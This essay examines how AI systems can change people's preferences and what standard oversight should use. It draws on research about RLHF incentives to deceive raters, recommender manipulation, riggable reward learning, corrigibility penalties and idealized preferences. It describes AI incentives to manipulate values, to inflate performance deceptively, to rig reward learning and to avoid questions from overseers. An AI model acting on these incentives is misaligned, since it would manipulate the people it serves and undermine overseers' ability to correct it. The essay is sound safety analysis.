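The fifty-year schools plan has a similar structure. Suppose residents who miss ordinary schools score the plan at −8 a year for the first ten years, and residents who grew up with the tutors then score it at +5 a year. Ordinary schools would have scored +2 every year. The plan loses by 70 to 80 over forty years but wins by 120 to 100 over fifty. The early residents object just as strongly in both calculations, but the longer one adds ten years of scores from people the tutors raised.

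### Final reward

Designers could instead let the person judge everything at the end, when they have had time to refine their views:

final reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Here θ_H is the person's state of mind after the last step, and it scores all the earlier steps too. In Bob's case, this removes even the short delay before influence pays:

| Steps | AI does nothing | AI always influences, real-time reward | AI always influences, final reward |
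|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Bob's initial objection has disappeared from the total, because by the end he no longer holds it.

Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training steers the chatbot towards responses that the second model scores highly. A rater judges a response only after reading it, so any flattery, air of authority or omission in it may already have affected the rater's state of mind.

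Carroll and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose. It treats every token (a word or part of one) as a step that can change the rater's preferences about the response, and assumes that raters return to the same state of mind before each new response. If a whole response counts as one step, the same training looks more like optimizing only for the next step.

There is better evidence for the underlying concern. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a counterpart for beliefs. Under certain conditions, when raters see only part of what happened, this kind of training is guaranteed to produce an AI that deceptively inflates its performance, goes to excessive lengths to make an impression, or both. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described experiments that trained a model to earn users' thumbs-up. He reported that ratings rose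 but that harmful behaviour emerged in rare cases, including one involving a user with a methamphetamine addiction.

Approval given after an explanation has the same structure as final reward. Suppose a developer trains the briefing AI on how strongly council members favour the plan when they vote. The engineer's and the former teacher's totals both rose by six points, his because of the trial results and hers because her preferences shifted. Training would give the AI the same credit for each, so it would not favour informing the engineer over changing the teacher's preferences. If changing people's values takes less effort than finding good evidence, training would encourage the AI to do more of it. Scoring the plan by what members wanted beforehand would remove the teacher's six points, but the AI would also get no credit for helping someone better understand what matters.

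### Looking only one step ahead

If an AI gets more reward by influencing people because this changes how they score later steps, designers could make it ignore those steps. With one-step reward, the AI chooses whatever the person scores highest right now. While Bob is in his natural state, it has no incentive to convert him, because he scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. But if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, he scores conspiracy theories at 100 and being left alone at −100, so the AI keeps showing them to him and has no reason to let him change back.

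Planning only one step ahead also fails when influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now, but it leaves readers disillusioned and less interested in later recommendations. Suppose a reader scores an ordinary article at 3 and clickbait at 4, but scores everything at 1 once clickbait has disappointed them. An AI that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait would score 4 + 9 = 13, while ordinary articles would score 30, so an AI that plans ten steps ahead chooses ordinary articles. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

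The ten-step AI still has an incentive to use clickbait on the last step, because nothing after that counts towards its reward. Nine articles followed by clickbait earn 31. If the council's vote is the last thing that counts towards the briefing AI's reward, that AI has the same incentive just before the vote, because any disillusionment afterwards won't reduce its reward.

A longer horizon can create new problems because it gives the AI time to influence people in ways that take many steps, such as building up an addiction. There may already be signs of something similar with AI companions. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. She is concerned about training on short-term preferences. A longer horizon might help with that, as it did with clickbait, or it might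 reward a system for creating the dependence.

No horizon is safe in general. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile from sixteen onwards. In another, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. That second example is contrived, but it shows that no simple rule about longer or shorter horizons can hold.

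It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube's system considered only one recommendation at a time, but it scored each by its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session, so the score already included what happened later. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up behaving like one that plans ahead. Similarly, if a developer rewards a system for each briefing based on whether the council still supports the plan a year later, the system has a one-year horizon, even if it writes only one briefing at a time.

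### Why the numbers can't choose

Most people would side with Bob's natural self. Carroll and colleagues give a second example to show why looking for a formula that does the same won't work.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energize her. When she is tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100. In that state, she wants the AI to nudge her even when she will be tired and won't want it to.

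Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, and the actions affect her state of mind in the same way. Any formula that uses only the structure of the problem must therefore treat them alike. It can either nudge both, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or leave both alone, which keeps Diana on the couch. Not everyone would nudge Diana, since that could be paternalistic, but anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs information that isn't in the model.

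The former teacher's case has the same problem. The AI's briefing could educate her by showing her something real about lonely children in ordinary classrooms, or brainwash her by exploiting her guilt about pupils she once failed, and her scores could change in exactly the same way.

The model leaves out how each preference change happened, but designers could add this information, including who directed the change and whether the person could have stopped it. Those are the features that matter in Ammann's account of legitimate value change. An objective could then treat the two briefings differently. But somebody would still have to decide which features count and how much, and the mathematics would only apply that decision. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice, especially for an AI that deals with all kinds of people and subjects.

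Making θ part of the state of the world doesn't help either. The model then looks like an ordinary MDP with one reward function, but designers still have to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose state includes the full history. A computer can therefore handle changing preferences once someone has decided which ones count.

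Another limitation of the model is that its reward functions score what happens in the world and what the AI does, but don't directly score a change from one state of mind to another. The former teacher might be happy to change her view of childhood by visiting classrooms, but object to changing it because of a clever briefing. The model can represent that wish only indirectly, through her scores for the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score such changes explicitly, which would bring the model closer to how people talk about manipulation.

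Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Some rely on a person's initial preferences, on how those preferences would have developed without the AI, on agreement among all the person's possible selves, or on a single privileged set of preferences. Each objective either permits influence that seems undesirable in some example or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

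### Work since 2024

Later research has questioned whether people have a single set of preferences even at one moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The layers can conflict and change at different speeds. The former teacher may care as much as ever about children learning to get along but no longer see the shared classroom as the way to achieve it. In that case her practical goal has changed but her deeper value hasn't, which is much less worrying. An AI that can't tell practical goals from deeper values may go wrong in other ways too, as the title of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) suggests.

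Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences helps to form them. People's answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. This is a problem for Carroll and colleagues' framework, which defines a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer at that time. If two methods give different answers on the same afternoon, it isn't clear that θ has changed.

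Some researchers want to make use of this sensitivity. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people to express their preferences in a form that fits the mathematical model used in training. It assumes that each task has a true reward function that training should recover. This assumption is reasonable for many tasks, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function covering all their past and future selves.

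People can also try to influence the AI. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment* (2025) is part of research that treats alignment as a game between users and platforms. A strategic user considers how their choice now will affect what the system offers later, while a myopic user picks what looks best now. A strategic Bob might skip a conspiracy video he is curious about, because watching it would bring him more of them. Steering a system this way is a burden, but users can reduce that burden by sending a costly signal, such as visibly spending effort. Bob can protect himself this way only while he still wants to, and only if he can foresee what the videos would do to him.

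Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI affects the development of preferences instead of asking which preferences to satisfy. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. For a council that will hear many briefings over fifty years, this approach is more suitable than choosing the preferences it has at one moment and keeping to them. But an AI could also influence what people endorse on reflection.

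## Anchoring oversight in preferences the AI has not influenced

If an AI can influence even what people endorse on reflection, overseers might judge its plans by preferences it hasn't influenced. They could record what people want before the AI talks to them, or estimate what people would have come to want if the AI had done nothing. Designers could also let the AI keep learning what people want, but in a way that prevents its actions from steering the result.

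Any of these would stop the AI from getting credit for the change in the former teacher's values, but it is less clear that they would serve her well.

### Preferences recorded in advance

In the framework that Carroll and colleagues use for changing preferences, an AI that serves a record of what someone wanted maximizes:

initial reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start, and the objective uses it to score every later step. Developers could easily end up with this objective by learning a reward function from a user's current judgments and then training the AI on long simulated conversations to maximize it.

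Before the briefing, a clerk could ask each council member to rate how good or bad various outcomes would be, and the AI would use those ratings for fifty years. The former teacher's rating of −8 for losing the shared classroom would stay fixed, so the AI would gain nothing by persuading her to raise it to −2.

The method works for Bob, the man whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, if someone records his preferences before he becomes one, because the AI then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences are recorded, the AI will always show him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, its best policy is to convert him back, whatever he now says. This is lock-in, where fixing one set of preferences prevents later, possibly better, ones from taking effect. Carroll and colleagues also give the more everyday example of a therapy chatbot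 that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later.

Updating the record may not help, because frequent updates let the AI's influence back in. If the AI has kept Bob a believer, he will tell the next interviewer that he wants more of the same. The council would have a similar problem with a yearly update, because each new record would include any effect the previous year's briefings had on the members' preferences. But a record that nobody updates preserves old mistakes.

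### Serving old preferences by changing the person

An AI that works from a fixed record of people's preferences can still have a reason to change those people, even though it is not rewarded for the change itself. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. An AI that serves his recorded preferences will do so, because they favor that life. By helping him get the life he asked for, the AI also changes his preferences. He now hates that life and scores each further step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it.

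Another of their examples gives scores based on a person's preferences both before and after the AI changes them. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, and he scores this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. By his original preferences, this is a perfect result and scores 0, but once he is anxious, he scores it at −5.

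The reader who is disillusioned by clickbait does no better. Before clickbait disappointed him, he gave it a score of 4 and an ordinary article a 3. By those recorded preferences, ten pieces of clickbait score 40 and ten ordinary articles score 30, so the AI serves only clickbait. But by the scores he would give each piece as he reads it, the total is only 13. The damage is to his attitude, so it doesn't show up in a record that leaves out later attitudes.

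A council that recorded only a wish for better exam results could be in the same position. Results might improve even though pupils had come to hate studying, and the plan would still have met the council's own standard for fifty years.

### What people would have wanted without the AI

People's preferences change without any help from an AI, so a fairer anchor might be the no-AI baseline, meaning how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call the matching objective natural shifts reward:

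natural shifts reward = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | AI does nothing) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

At each step, the method averages the plan's scores across every state of mind the person could have reached without the AI, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the former teacher would have adopted her new view of childhood within ten years anyway. The plan's score for the tenth year is then 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × (+3) = −1.2. It would break even if the chance were 50%. This allows her some moral growth, but only as much as she would have managed without the AI.

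Carroll and three colleagues applied the idea to recommender systems in 2022. Working with simulated users, they inferred each user's preferences from past behaviour and learned how those preferences tend to change. Such estimates are meant to let designers penalize a recommender for the shifts it causes, but not for those that would have happened anyway.

The baseline doesn't help Derek. Without the AI's influence, he would have kept his ambition, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. The clickbait reader would also have kept his original tastes, so he still gets clickbait.

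Designers could go further and make the baseline a constraint. The AI may then maximize the person's scores at each moment, but only with policies that keep the probability of every possible sequence of states of mind the same as in the baseline. This protects Derek and the reader, but it also rules out nearly everything an adviser does, because an explanation has to change someone's state of mind to explain anything. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that met the constraint was to do nothing.

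### Removing the incentive without preventing the change

A less drastic approach is to let people's values change but make sure the AI gains nothing from the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if designers don't want an AI to have any incentive to control it. People's preferences are a clear case. With this approach, nobody has to decide which preferences an AI should encourage, a task the paper calls "unenviable".

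The method uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which the council's briefing affects the vote along two paths, one through the members' forecasts and one through their values. A path-specific objective rewards the AI only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the diagram, which here is the members' values. The AI would therefore be rewarded for affecting the vote by changing the engineer's forecast, but not by changing the former teacher's values.

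A path-specific objective gives the AI no reason to encourage or prevent the teacher's visit to a tutoring centre. An AI told to keep her values constant would have a reason to stop her from going, in case she liked it.

Values can still change by accident. In the experiment on the Seattle general strike, ordinary AI summaries shifted readers' opinions although nobody had told the model to take a side. Accidental effects would be fairly harmless in settings with a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Carroll and colleagues point out that the simulated recommender system in Farquhar's paper lacks this property, and they doubt that many real settings have it. The method also requires someone to separate forecasts from values before training begins.

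### Penalizing every change of values

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a formula for corrigibility that penalizes accidental changes as well. As *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* explains, he compares people's values under the AI's policy with what they would be if the AI did nothing. His formula multiplies two quantities:

corrigibility = increase in people's power × similarity of their values to the baseline

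Power here roughly means how far people's own actions make the world go the way they want. Harms needs the second factor, similarity, because an AI that maximized only people's power would have no reason to avoid brainwashing them. Similarity is 1 when the values are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge.

Suppose the former teacher would have a 90% chance of valuing the shared classroom highly if the AI did nothing, and a 50% chance after the briefing. One similarity measure that Harms suggests gives:

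similarity = exp(−[0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1)]) = 0.6

To score equally well, the briefing would have to increase the council's power by two thirds more than a briefing that left her values alone. The penalty is the same whether the AI taught her something or exploited her guilt.

Harms himself admits that his measure discourages the AI from helping people to change in ways they would welcome, even through something "as benign as talking about the history of philosophy". He offers it as a stopgap because he knows of nothing better.

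A critic raised another problem. If a lobbying firm would have manipulated the council without the AI, the manipulated values are the baseline, and an AI that protects the members moves their values away from it. Harms agreed, adding that an AI scored against this baseline couldn't even give people tools to protect themselves, and that in the extreme it might manipulate them on the firm's behalf if the firm were absent. He had also noticed that if an AI did nothing, its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, the first AI scores best by making the same changes itself.

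He fixes this by comparing the AI's policy with a very short pause instead of permanent inaction. For example, the AI might freeze for one minute whenever it receives an extremely rare random signal. The baseline is whatever people would value during that minute, which is close to what they value now. An AI can help keep out a manipulator without moving people's values far from that baseline.

But a short pause can't reveal slow influence. If weekly contact with an AI reduces the weight that the former teacher puts on the classroom by 0.5%, no single week's change will look suspicious. After five years, her −8 will be −8 × 0.995²⁶⁰, or about −2.2, nearly as large a shift as the briefing caused in one evening. A longer comparison would catch this, but it brings back the problems of the lobbying firm and the replacement AI.

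### Learning that the AI cannot steer

An AI that keeps learning what people want doesn't freeze their preferences, but if its reward depends on what it learns, it can gain by steering its learning toward the answer that brings the most reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer as final. The mother will say banker, and the father will say doctor. Success as a banker is easy and brings a reward of 10, while success as a doctor is hard and brings a reward of 1, so the child gets more reward by choosing to ask the mother.

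A child who knows this and wants a high score will ask the mother. Suppose asking her also lowers the score by one point, whichever career the child ends up with. She is then the worse parent to ask by either standard, but asking her still earns 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father earns 1. The child changes the result without changing either parent's mind, just by choosing whom to ask. An AI could do the same by consulting parents instead of teachers about a school plan.

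Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule this out to different degrees:

- A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the AI does can change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over all the possible answers. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
- A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the AI can discover but not change.

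Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and the AI gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

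Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make learning uninfluenceable. If people tell an AI to pursue whatever goal somebody writes down and puts in an envelope in the next hour, the AI can write the goal itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that somebody *would have* written had they never switched it on, forging a note is useless, because the forgery is no evidence of what that person would have written.

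They compared the two approaches in a small simulated world where an agent can walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 points per move. They counted the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks and stays undecided if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent pursues whatever the mother would say.

| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own standard | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
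|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same as each other | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for oversight. The agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and it does better by its own standard if it never asks. Similarly, an AI whose plan suits a vague mandate would have a reason to avoid questions that might lead the council to make the mandate precise.

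This protection makes mistakes hard to correct, though. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. But overseers want to be able to correct an AI when they find they gave it the wrong goal. Letting the council revise its instructions after a briefing allows the AI to influence the revision, while forbidding revisions leaves any mistake in the first instructions in place for fifty years, which is the same lock-in problem as before.

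### A veto for every possible self

Another way to avoid choosing between someone's earlier and later selves is to act only where they all agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every state of mind the person could reach expects at least as much from it as from an AI that does nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

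EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had suggested a simpler version for nudges, in which people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens.

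The rule can allow an AI to change people. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career.

Such agreement is rare. This is what each anchor recommends in four of the examples:

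| Anchor | Bob, not yet a believer | Derek | Clickbait reader | Diana, tired on her couch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| No change from the baseline | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary articles | Leave her alone |
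| Every self must agree | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Ordinary articles | Leave her alone |

In the clickbait example, showing ordinary articles counts as inaction, so inaction is the only option recommended under the two strictest anchors. That suits Bob better than Diana, who might have welcomed a nudge to exercise.

The deadlock is likely to get worse as an AI becomes more persuasive, because the rule gives a vote to every self the AI *could* produce, whether or not it does. If an AI could talk a council member into opposing all formal education, that hypothetical self could veto a modest reading programme. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

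The rule isn't completely safe either. It lets the AI frighten Charlie about dehydration, because his calm and anxious selves all prefer that he drink more than he does. Anxiety lowers an anxious self's score for both courses of action, so it never counts against frightening him. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this result is acceptable.

On the council, the former teacher's earlier self would veto the tutoring plan, since she scores it at −3 and keeping ordinary schools at 0. The engineer's earlier self opposed the plan too, but only because he doubted that the tutors worked. He would therefore also veto it if the rule uses his old forecast rather than the corrected one.

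### Finding a baseline when AI is everywhere

In the three-arm test on residents, half of the group that heard no briefing approved of the plan. That is a reasonable baseline for measuring the effect of one briefing, but it doesn't show what people would want without AI, because many of those residents will have already asked a chatbot about schools. Their children may have AI tutors at home, and the journalists they read may use AI to draft articles. Members of a review panel that the briefing AI has never addressed would have had the same kinds of exposure to AI.

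Using surveys from before chatbots would avoid this, but it would mean judging a fifty-year plan by the views of people who had never seen an AI tutor. Other things had also influenced those views.

Even for a single system, someone has to decide what counts as inaction, the baseline for measuring influence. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news because they expected a simple recommender based on users' votes to show it, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. For a council's AI, inaction could mean staying silent, handing over the raw trial data or letting a human official give the briefing. Each would leave the members with different views, so whoever picks the baseline partly decides how much influence the AI appears to have. Carroll and colleagues still find such a baseline useful for analysis, and advise more caution about influence wherever it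 is hard to define.

### Correcting facts while holding values fixed

Preferences from before a briefing may also rest on mistakes. If the council froze its members' first votes, it would keep a vote that the engineer based on an outdated forecast. It would do better to freeze the values behind the votes and apply them to the best available forecast. The engineer would then count as a supporter of the plan, and the former teacher still as an opponent.

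In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objected to Harms's proposal on the grounds that even plain, true facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he means to protect what people value for its own sake, not the plans they make to get it. An AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which will change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but said he had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

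Overseers can use the distinction without building it into an AI. Suppose the council votes 7 to 2 for the plan after the briefing. The clerk then combines each member's recorded values with forecasts that outside experts have checked, and finds that only four members would favour the plan on that basis. At least three votes depend on something besides the facts. Those members may have good reasons, but the council now knows which members to ask for them before it commits to the plan for fifty years.

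The calculation depends on the recorded values, which can themselves contain factual beliefs. The former teacher's move from −8 to −2 was a change of values, but another member could make the same move just by learning a fact. Suppose he cares about children learning to get along, rates their complete failure to learn it at −8, and assumes that tutoring at home would cause that failure. If he then learns that sports clubs and shared lunches would preserve three quarters of what the classroom provides, only a quarter of the loss remains, and his rating moves to −2. A clerk who had recorded only −8 for "losing the shared classroom" would wrongly conclude that the AI had changed his values.

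The stories about pigs are ambiguous in the same way. If Harms's recorded value is a certain degree of concern for pigs, the stories could change that value. But if it is concern for any animal that can suffer, true stories about how much pigs suffer correct a mistake about where that concern applies.

The clerk could therefore ask about more basic values, such as what the classroom is for. These answers depend on fewer factual assumptions, so they are less likely to contain mistakes, but they also give the council less guidance. Nearly every member would agree, before and after the briefing, that children should flourish, but that is compatible with both the tutoring plan and ordinary schools. Somebody still has to work out what flourishing requires, and if the council leaves that to the AI, the AI again helps set the standard for judging its own plan.

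## Anchoring oversight in idealized preferences

The council could instead judge influence by its members' idealized preferences about childhood, meaning what they would conclude with all the facts and enough time to think. Influence is acceptable if it moves people towards those conclusions and suspect if it moves them away.

Suppose that after years of careful thought the former teacher would rate the loss of the shared classroom at −3. The briefing moved her rating from −8 to −2, so it cut her error from 5 points to 1. If she would have settled on −7 instead, the same briefing raised her error from 1 point to 5. The rule allows an AI to teach people, unlike a rule based on a record of their old preferences, and it needs no definition of manipulation. But applying it requires someone to find out whether she would settle on −3 or −7.

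### Ideal observers and informed desires

The idea of idealized preferences comes from philosophers trying to explain what makes something right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

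In 1979, Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to each person's desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. A man who wants to be a lawyer only because his parents admired lawyers might stop wanting it. Brandt ruled out some kinds of influence, including loaded language and the prestige of whoever supplies the facts. An eloquent AI with a reputation for being right would have trouble supplying facts without such influence.

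In 1986, Peter Railton added a step by defining what is good for you as what a fully informed version of you would want *you* to want in your actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton needs the extra step because a fully informed person's own wants can be a poor guide for someone who lacks that information. For example, a teacher who knew everything would have no use for an expert report, but she would want her actual self to read one.

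In the framework that Carroll and colleagues use, an AI that serves idealized preferences maximizes:

privileged reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*)

Here θ* is the state of mind that designers treat as correct, and they use it to score every step. Designers still have to choose θ*, and the AI can have a reason to move people away from it, as it did with Derek, the would-be poet. Carroll and colleagues add that the states of mind people aspire to may be impossible to reach. Their analysis leaves such states out, and they expect including them to require even more value judgments.

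### One mind and many lives

To compare two kinds of childhood properly, the teacher would need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel argued in 1994 that one person may be unable to hold all this knowledge at once. The experience of some lives depends partly on not knowing the alternatives, as with an Amish person who has never learned what the wider society offers. A fully informed person who tried that life would still know the alternatives, so her experience would be different.

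Someone who lives several lives in order to compare them could forget each one before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But recovering them could be a shock that distorts her judgment, and each remembered life would come with its own standard for judging the others.

In a related argument from 1995, Connie Rosati claimed that to appreciate a life, you need the traits that shape how the person living it experiences it. A shy child and a sociable one, for example, experience the same classroom differently. Anyone who could take up every such viewpoint would be very unlike the former teacher, so it isn't obvious why their verdict should have authority over her.

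The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something Carlsmith can't understand, and it warns him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

A defender of idealized preferences can settle for less than full information. Someone who has lived in two cities can compare them better than someone who has lived in only one, even though neither has lived everywhere. The council members could likewise talk to adults who grew up with each kind of schooling. Their preferences would then be better informed, but nobody could say they were final.

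### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed idealized preferences as the goal for a superintelligent AI. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's "volition", which is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

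Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity in several steps:

1. *Knew more.* The AI works out what people would want if it corrected their factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes.
2. *Thought faster.* It gives them more time and ability to think, so that they notice better ways to get what they want.
3. *Were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but he really hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI works out what Fred would want with less hatred, and the wish to kill disappears.
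4. *Had grown up farther together.* It models people influencing one another, because nobody develops their values alone in a padded cell.
5. *Cohere.* It looks for strong agreement among the results. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a firm, clear one held by 10%. Where the outcome depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open.
6. *Extrapolated as we wish.* People's own wishes determine which parts of their personalities count, and can replace the whole procedure.

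Yudkowsky also measures how far a result lies from what people think now. A short distance means that they would readily agree once someone explained it. A medium distance requires long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. He trusts distant selves more when they warn against something than when they recommend it. If there were an 80% chance that they would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow today, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy any. (In the same essay he had second thoughts about building such rules in from the start, because they could make a bad first version hard to replace.)

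Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the ordinary practices that later generations might consider a crime. The procedure could therefore endorse the tutoring plan even if it horrified all nine council members, and their horror wouldn't show that the procedure had failed. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, since many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

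He is much more cautious about people who make such claims on behalf of others. They should claim only what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should not make the claim for him.

### Letting later selves decide

Another approach is to leave the hard questions to people who have had longer to think. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Most of the report is about getting an AI to reveal facts that it knows but people can't see, such as that someone has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they consider how honest answers to such plain questions could guide an AI on matters that nobody understands yet.

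They call the answer indirect normativity. Designers specify how people should work out the goal instead of specifying the goal itself:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the future that each would lead to.
2. A person looks at the versions of herself who might exist tomorrow. She asks the AI factual questions about them, such as whether they have eaten, and picks the one she would most trust to decide.
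3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI takes the action that, by its prediction, the last person in the chain would like best.

The former teacher would therefore only need to judge today whether she would be in a good position to carry on tomorrow, rather than judge fifty years of tutoring. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to predict distant opinions in any detail. Until people have made up their minds, it only has to keep them safe and preserve their ability to act later. A plan that closes most schools now fits that approach poorly.

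Small mistakes could accumulate along the chain. If each daily link had a one in 1,000 chance of going permanently wrong, the chance that the whole chain was still sound would be 69% after a year and about 3% after ten. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

### What protects the people in the chain

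The people in the chain go on living ordinary lives while they deliberate, and the AI defends them. Its honest answers show whether they are actually alive and well or only look that way on camera, but don't reveal subtle manipulation. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone inspecting her future self can see that this self is fed and unhurt, but may not see that a clever talker has changed her values.

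They offer two further protections. One is to have a future judged by someone who doesn't live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people who do live in it easy to please. The other is to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened in similar circumstances.

Suppose a marketer picks a ten-second advertisement to show you, and five years later it has led you to devote your life to making paperclips. You can't find anything wrong with how you came to want this. But before seeing the advertisement, you wouldn't have cared which of many advertisements you saw, and after almost any of the others, you would think devoting your life to paperclips was a bad idea. The version of you who loves paperclips is an outlier, which is a reason to distrust her even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

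The council could apply the same reasoning to briefings. Suppose its members would have been equally happy to hear any of 50 accurate briefings, and 46 of them would have left the former teacher opposed to the plan. If the AI happened to use one of the other four, the council would have reason to doubt her approval. But this test would not detect a bias that all 50 briefings shared.

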